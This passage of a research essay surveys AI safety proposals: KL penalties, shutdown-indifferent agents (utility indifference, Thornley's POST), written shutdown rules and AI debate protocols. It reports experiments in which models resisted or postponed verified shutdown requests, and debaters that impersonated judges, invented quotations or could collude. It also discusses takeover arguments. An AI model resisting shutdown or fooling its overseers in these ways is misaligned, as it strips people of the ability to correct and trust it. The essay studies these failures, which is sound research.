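Cohen and colleagues predicted unusually clearly that an objection will return as AI systems become more capable. A weak agent can't find the strategies with a low KL penalty that the theorem describes, and a crude base model may rule out strange behaviour because it approximates Bayesian inference poorly. Improving both the agent and the base model would remove this accidental protection.

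Researchers could test the prediction with a demonstrator whose behaviour they know exactly, such as a program that never takes a certain simple action. They would train a series of imitators on its records, each larger and with more data than the last. They would then put each imitator in a situation that none of the records contain, and measure how far, in nats of KL divergence, an agent would have to depart from the imitator to take the forbidden action every time. The theorem suggests that this divergence will stay low. If it stayed near 15 nats as the imitators improved, a limit of 20 nats would never be safe. If it rose from 15 to 150, the prediction would be wrong for real networks, and the penalty would become more reliable with scale.

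The second half of the test would give RL agents of increasing ability the same imitator, the same total budget and a reward that favours the forbidden action. The results would confirm the objection if stronger agents took that action more often, and especially if they behaved normally until something unprecedented happened. Repeating the runs without the penalty would show whether RL's tendency to stay near its starting model protects against actions that an agent has a strong incentive to take.

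## AI that accepts being switched off: from utility indifference to incomplete preferences

If a KL penalty or some other limit fails, people can still turn the AI off, provided it lets them. Omohundro's chess robot would not let them. The shutdown problem is to design an AI that stops when people tell it to, does not interfere with their decision, and otherwise does its job well.

Suppose an agent expects 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running and 0 if it stops, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If disabling the button uses up 1 unit, disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximizes expected units disables the button, even if it places no value on its own existence.

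Rewarding the agent for stopping works only if the reward is neither too small nor too large. With a reward of 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 to the agent, less than the 9 it gets by preventing a press. With a reward of 20, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. If it can't reach the button, it may behave badly enough to make someone else press it. When either kind of interference lowers the agent's utility by 1, only rewards between 8 and 12 remove both incentives, and the range narrows as that loss shrinks.

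### Utility indifference

MIRI's Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used the shutdown button as a small model of a larger problem. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. For the button, they set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
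4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Utility indifference, a technique of their coauthor Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S one that favours shutting down. The agent maximizes U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the action it took beforehand and

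f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 1,000 units from running, f rises to 1,000. The agent always expects the same utility with or without a press, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. After a press it still shuts down, because f doesn't depend on what it does next.

Soares and colleagues then showed that the method fails requirement 4, because before any press the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose it writes software for construction machines. Making them obey the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 units. Disobedient machines would lower U_S by 1,000 after a press, but f rises by just over 1,000 and cancels the loss. Disobedient machines are therefore worth 10 to the agent and obedient ones 9.99, so it builds disobedient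 ones. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes agents act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

In the second failure, a coin toss gives the agent 10 units for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that can't reach its button might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people press the button. It also has an incentive to stop people pressing the button after good luck, so requirements 2 and 3 both fail.

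They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure. The first looked harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They concluded that the problem was wide open and that solving it might require giving up utility maximization.

### Preferences with gaps

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops that framework's assumption of completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally. If it values them equally, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, which is why the compensation for stopping had to be so exact.

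People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the flavours can represent this, because pistachio would need the same number as both mints, while mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

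Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent with POST prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

An agent like this might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's proof that it won't has four main steps:

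1. In the real world, resisting shutdown changes the probability of each length but does not make any length impossible.
2. A competent agent won't pay to change the odds among results if it has no preference between them. Someone who lets a wheel choose their ice cream has no reason to bribe the person who spins it.
3. A POST agent therefore never pays to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality.
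4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, so a neutral agent doesn't resist.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown means giving up one paperclip, but it makes the agent much more likely to run for longer.

| Choice | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Expected paperclips |
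|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses by the last column and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is as bad as the critics feared.

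Thornley proves that, under a few further conditions, the agent adds up its utilities for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. It behaves like a person who is certain that they can't change when they will die. Such a person would still save money. The agent would choose an investment that pays 0 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late over one that pays 1 either way, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1.

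Such a person might also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent steals $2 for its user instead of earning $1, even though the theft raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99% and will probably cost the user $100 later. Thornley replies that people can stop this agent and retrain it to care about the law. Developers would have to get POST right on the first attempt, but could correct the agent's other preferences later.

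Both failures of utility indifference remain in a weaker form. A neutral agent may still manage the news, for example by building a robot that resists shutdown only after a lucky event. Thornley expects this to be rare because the agent must commit itself in advance, which uses resources. A neutral agent also has no reason to spend resources on obedient helpers. Thornley answers that the easiest helper to make is a copy of the agent, which would be neutral too. This answer is less reassuring when the agent can use another company's model as a helper.

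### Would the gaps close?

Omohundro's traveller wasted money by going in circles, and critics have made a similar argument against incomplete preferences. Someone with no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. Each trade is acceptable, but the person ends up with plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A capable agent might protect itself by filling in the missing preferences, which would bring back its interest in avoiding shutdown.

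Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Once it has given up the chocolate chips, it refuses to trade the pistachio for plain mint. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice between two flavours then depends on what it held before. Thornley argues that engineers need only ask whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. He also points out that a neutral agent's preferences are complete over the choices it faces in use, where every option leaves every length possible. But he concedes that neutral agents violate another standard axiom, independence, and that money pumps also exist for agents that violate it.

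The reply refutes the claim that preference gaps must lead to losses, but it doesn't show that the gaps would survive further training. Ordinary RL reinforces choosing whichever trajectory length earns more reward, and an agent that learns to choose that length every time has acquired the preference Thornley wants to avoid.

### Training an agent to toss a coin

The training method makes repetition costly. An agent plays the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices of length. In round i, it collects coins worth c out of a possible m for the length it chose, and its reward is

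(c / m) × λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

Here n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In round three, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run about 1.11. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best by choosing a length at random, then collecting all the coins it can.

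The method first worked on simple agents in Thornley's *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, then trained neural networks on small grid games where a button delays shutdown. They scored how randomly each agent chose between run lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for choosing as if by a fair coin flip. On new games, agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0, and agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The agents trained with the new reward also collected more of the coins available for their chosen length, about 74% compared with 64% to 67% for the others. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that random choices prevent overfitting.

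A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also trains two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 2,048 multiple-choice questions about jobs such as writing a policy memo, where the model could keep its default running time or request more. Before training, Qwen gave the longer options an average probability of 99.5% and Llama 79%. After training, both averages were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose the worse result for a given running time.

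The more important test used questions of a kind not used in training. In one, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, in which case it scores 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, in which case it scores 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers the scores to 3 and 8. Interfering raises its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a maximizer would interfere and a neutral agent would not. Over 500 such questions, training reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For each model, the share of questions on which interfering was the more likely answer fell from more than half to 1% or less.

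This is generalization, but under the theorem, a neutral agent never interferes. A model that draws its answers from these probabilities would still interfere about one time in four. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length, which suggests that it partly learned to avoid the topic. The models only answered questions about shutdown and never acted in a setting where they could resist it.

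Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method measures usefulness too generously. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and puts more coins within reach. The trained agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The size of the tax in practice depends on how often an agent must secure its own running time, since people could also grant it more.

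### Telling a model to accept shutdown

A more direct method is to write down that models must accept shutdown and train them on the text. OpenAI's Model Spec already contains such a rule. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet about its effects. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft's earlier *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably shut a model down.

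In 2015 Soares and colleagues argued against adding rules to an agent that already has reasons to resist shutdown. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. A clever agent would look for forms of manipulation that the rules failed to define. Thornley likewise notes that the meaning of "resisting" depends on what people want. An agent may avoid shutdown by pleasing its user with good work, but not by manipulating them. Language models have largely learned this distinction from human text, which makes a written rule much more useful than it was in 2015. But a model that understands the rule may still not give it priority over its task.

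Thorstad thinks the theorems exaggerate the difficulty because they leave out the request to shut down. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares even a little about people's wishes may likewise prefer to keep running but stop when asked, especially since an urgent request is evidence that something has gone wrong. Soares and colleagues had already raised a concern about agents that learn their goals from people. If programmers tell such an agent to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, it may drug people and resist being turned off because its measure of satisfaction is rising. Thorstad's argument requires an agent that gives weight to the request itself, and training on written principles is an attempt to produce one.

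### Do language models resist?

Thorstad describes the best-known experiment, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues first released in 2025. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

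Those models had instructions to finish the problems and none to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A drive for self-preservation should have made resistance more likely in that case, so the models were probably trying to finish their task. This weakens the experiment as evidence of a survival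 drive. The result is less reassuring about shutdown, because the old argument doesn't depend on such a drive, and the agent in the opening example also resists only for the sake of its task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), by another team that includes Thornley, removed much of the ambiguity. The team inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming and computer tasks, gave each model an explicit way to stop, and let it confirm the request was genuine by checking a digital signature. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, 11.7% on the terminal tasks. Four of the models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, never exceeded 1.1%.

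Without the signature check, the rate on terminal tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Some of this was probably reasonable caution, since a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned the request was genuine. Such cases make up less than 1% of all responses in each of the three settings, but they are the clearest evidence of the old problem. Models often said the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because its completed work was "unsubmitted". About a fifth of the failures in the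 developer sessions were more innocent, with the model agreeing to stop but choosing the command for postponing.

### What would count against each revival

Thornley's proposal answers part of the objection by showing that an agent can pursue its goals competently without caring when it stops, which critics had thought impossible. The agent can have preferences between outcomes of the same length but none between outcomes of different lengths. This holds even for very capable agents with bad goals. But such an agent could still manage the news or use disobedient helpers, and nobody has yet produced the required preferences in a capable agent.

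Training on written principles changes the question of shutdown. The 2015 argument still holds for an agent that maximizes a fixed utility function, but current models usually stop when asked because they have learned to follow requests. When they don't stop, the cause mostly seems to be a tendency to finish the task, which RL on long tasks may strengthen.

To test Thornley's proposal, researchers could train a capable agent to be neutral and then continue with ordinary RL on tasks where running longer earns more. If the agent started giving something up to run longer, its preferences would have become complete, and the objection would apply again. Researchers should also repeat the language-model test on larger models. The theory predicts that the remaining 23% to 30% will fall towards zero as models become more competent, so a level or rising rate would count against it.

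For written principles, the best test is to vary how much the agent would lose by stopping. Researchers would send the same verified shutdown request to agents with a minute, a day or a month of unfinished work. If refusals stay close to zero throughout, the rule has priority over the task. If they increase with the amount of unfinished work, the agent is weighing shutdown against its task, as the agent in the opening example does. Researchers would also have to watch what agents do before any request arrives, because ShutdownMod only measures responses to requests and would miss an agent that hides its mistakes so that nobody wants to stop it.

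## AI debate: from the 2018 proposal to prover-estimator debate

An AI that accepts being switched off is safer only if people notice when they should switch it off. That is hard when its work is too complicated for them to check. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed that a second AI could help by arguing against the first.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AIs each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate.

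The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a user asks where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about every destination, because the debate follows one line of argument down to a fact the judge can assess.

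Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a program that must finish in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI supplies answers for it to check, it can also handle NP, the class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn of debate seems to let the program judge harder problems. With perfect play and enough turns, it can correctly judge every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time.

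For example, suppose Alice overstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also say how many of them are in the lower half, which fixes her count for the upper half. At least one of these two counts is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then has to split that half the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

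Bob can always pick a false half because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have to manage without it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people in both roles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to get correct answers from experts on subjects the judges did not know. The later experiments used physics puzzles. The team accepted only judges who passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

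Dishonest debaters avoided questions and made ambiguous statements that they could reinterpret later. The team found remedies, such as letting an AI debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. In *Debate update* (2020), however, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

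Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, exactly one step is false, and the judge has time to check only one. If Bob knows which step is false, he points to it and wins. If he doesn't, he can only pick a step at random, and 999 times out of 1,000 the judge will find it true. Bob may be certain that the answer is wrong, but all he can say about any step is that it has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument whose 1,000 steps are all true, so the judge sees almost the same debate in both cases. To catch the error with 95% probability, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

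An argument is much easier to test if a few false steps can't make its conclusion false. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 200 steps are false. When it is false, 14 random checks would find a false step about 96% of the time.

Alice can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. She can defend each of them with two more claims of the same kind. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

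In a simple example from cryptography, a fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which.

Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could learn to distrust this argument, but the physics arguments looked more like honest ones, and the team could apparently construct them for every question it was studying. The honest arguments also contained dozens of claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws, so this was a demonstration by a few skilled people, without a measured success rate.

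This objection assumes debaters with limited powers, whereas many older objections in AI safety assume an AI with unlimited powers. The arrival of language models therefore did not weaken it. Fixing debate required a method that works even when the debaters cannot find the flaw in an argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under suitable rules, an honest debater can succeed with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. For example, a programming AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

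*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If the version for people needs the square of the AI's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the shortcut that made debate attractive.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate brings the shortcut back by changing Bob's job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make Alice the prover, who breaks the argument into parts, and Bob the estimator, who only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Slightly simplified, the protocol works like this:

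1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's number is too high or too low, and splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer works out how likely these numbers make the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction Alice bet on, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
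5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains, and this verdict settles Alice's last bet.

The stakes rise each round, so the human verdict counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first number.

Take an argument with 1,024 steps and one hidden false step, which Alice reveals by splitting it in half ten times. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He says that exactly one half is sound and that it could equally well be either, which gives each half 50%. When Alice picks one, he gives each of its halves 75%, then 87.5% in the next round, and about 99.9% for the single step at the end. His numbers fit together at every stage, so Alice can expect to gain nothing from the comparisons. If she bets at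 the end that the step is true, her expected gain is

(1023/1024) × (1/1024) − (1/1024) × (1023/1024) = 0

She could profit only by knowing better than Bob where the flaw is, and she doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, with computation comparable to hers. His probabilities may be wrong, but on average Alice can't distinguish them from the truth well enough to benefit. The proof builds this Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice may offer only a few at a time.

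### The stability assumption

An honest Alice must also be able to win. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same numbers as before. The numbers are still consistent with each other, so Alice gains only when the judge finds the last step true, and then only 1/1024 of the final stake. An honest Alice earns about 0.001 and a dishonest one earns 0. That difference could hardly affect training, and the protocol does no better here than checking steps at random.

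The guarantee for honest provers is useful only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 20 of the 80 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 80/20, or 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In a chain of 80 steps that all have to hold, a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to an 80% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

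An honest Alice can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) with d levels of splitting. Suppose every claim rests on three true subclaims, any two of which are enough. Then ρ is 1.5, and after ten levels she can expect at least about 1/86, although the full argument has 59,049 steps. If every claim needs all three subclaims, ρ is 3 and this minimum falls to 1/177,147.

Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and Bob can resist false answers whether or not stability holds. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the true answer too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable for conclusions drawn from a lot of uncertain evidence, as in science or law. For mathematical proofs, which are usually unstable, they suggest having a computer check the proof.

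An error in the original definition of stability invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later joined the paper as coauthors. The corrected paper dates from July 2026.

### Training language models to debate

Early experiments mostly used debate to help a judge, without training the debaters. They often compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made the judge more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to show.

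*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The most informative training experiment comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge that supplied the reward. In one condition, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution that the judge scored directly. In the other, the same model also played Bob, who critiqued Alice's solution before the judge scored it. Bob lost whatever Alice gained in the judge's votes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

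Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

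Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the lasting accuracy matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy was at its peak and they should stop training.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but might also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. With a judge that could not reason at length, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of that judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, argue in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that Bob's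 lies are acceptable in principle, because only Alice's first answer is used after training.

This experiment supports the 2018 proposal but does not test obfuscated arguments, since Alice never splits her argument into subclaims for further debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did use the prover-estimator protocol to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long texts. The models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from this kind of training, and they do not consider the result a refutation of the protocol. They think the problem goes beyond the size of their models, but grant that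 small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They did not test hidden flaws, but their result does show that a good estimator can be hard to train.

### When people are the judges

The theorems assume that people answer small questions correctly. Two studies from October 2026 measured how people judge debates between AIs.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. With two options, however, 57.6% is not far above chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among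 AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the manipulation. Training might help the opponent counter these tactics, but it might also make the manipulation more effective.

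Systematic errors in human judgment are especially harmful in prover-estimator debate because Alice chooses where the debate goes. Suppose people always accept claims in technical language, and Alice steers the debate to a false one. If Bob honestly gives it a low probability, the verdict counts against him. If he instead predicts the verdict, his estimate may be inconsistent with his earlier ones, which also counts against him.

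### Beyond the theorems

Some knowledge does not come in steps that a layperson can check. An experienced physicist may sense, from hundreds of earlier problems, that one approach to a new problem will get messy. Barnes and Christiano expected debate to work poorly for this kind of knowledge, which comes from patterns in data. Language models acquire much of their knowledge the same way.

The theorems also assume that both AIs try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model becomes that badly misaligned. A deceptively aligned model might debate well in training and behave differently afterwards.

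*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what developers would have to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI from sabotaging research inside an AI company. The AI must have learned to play the debate game well, good play must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the claim that good play implies honesty, and only if the judge is reliable.

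### A narrower objection

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano argued that a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. This objection assumed that an honest opponent has to locate the flaw. Prover-estimator debate answers part of the objection, under its own assumptions, by changing the rules so that an honest opponent only needs to give the right odds.

They also argued that a judge cannot tell such an argument from an honest one that is equally long and fragile. The new protocol still can't tell them apart, so it rejects both. One critic therefore doubted that it solves the original examples. The remaining objection is that many true and important answers may have no stable argument. This is close to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that people could trust only arguments that are short or robust. The new protocol improves on this by allowing a robust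 argument to contain parts that neither debater can settle.

To measure how often stable arguments exist, researchers could collect difficult questions that a strong model reliably answers correctly, such as whether a large program meets its specification. The model would produce the most stable argument it can for each answer. The researchers would then give each subclaim a 1% chance of being wrong, let an adversary choose which errors occur together, and measure how often the conclusion changes. Over five levels, errors that grow by a factor of 1.5 per level are multiplied by about 8, while errors that grow by a factor of 5 are multiplied by 3,125, which would leave an honest prover with almost no reward. The stability assumption would fail in practice if errors grew that fast for most questions people care about.

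A training experiment could use pairs of equally complex programs, one sound and one with a planted bug that neither model can find. If the prover received almost no reward for defending either program, even against an estimator with accurate probabilities, the protocol would be safe but useless for such questions. If the prover received as much reward for defending the flawed programs as an honest prover should receive for defending the sound ones, training would have failed to produce the estimator that should exist according to the theorem.

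## Fixing AI step by step, with earlier AI helping

Engineers rarely get a new technology right at the first attempt, so they build a version, see how it fails, and fix the problems in the next one. Many AI developers expect to make AI safe in the same way. They would release systems gradually, learn from the failures, and use each generation to help align the next, for example by having one AI criticize another's work in a debate. Long before language models, critics objected that there might be no time for repairs, and that the worst failure would leave nobody to make them.

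### No time to react

In the 2008 debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky warned that people could not count on having time to react, and compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.06% larger than the last, their number doubles after about 1,155 generations, which takes a tenth of a second in a mass of plutonium past a certain threshold. The growth is smooth, but the reaction can deliver a fatal dose of radiation before a bystander can take a breath. He thought the stakes were too high to trust to "luck and later correction".

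He also expected progress to speed up once AI did the research. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months while people do the work, and each doubling also doubles the speed of AI researchers. After a first doubling in 18 months, the next ones take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. No real process could continue like this, but a few steps would be enough for progress to outpace any repair.

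Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to have a team build computer tools and use them to build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work. Language models came from a large community and many small improvements, as Hanson expected, but they now do some of the work of improving themselves.

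### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes an argument that depends much less on speed. It says that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, but at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone if it is misaligned. They have to align that system on the first try, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

A supporter of gradual repair can reply that if progress is smooth, the first dangerous system will closely resemble the last safe one, so the same repairs should work. Yudkowsky's answer is that some problems appear only at high capability, or come back after a first patch. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit by taking control and loses 9 if it tries and fails. With a probability of success p, trying is worth

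p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9

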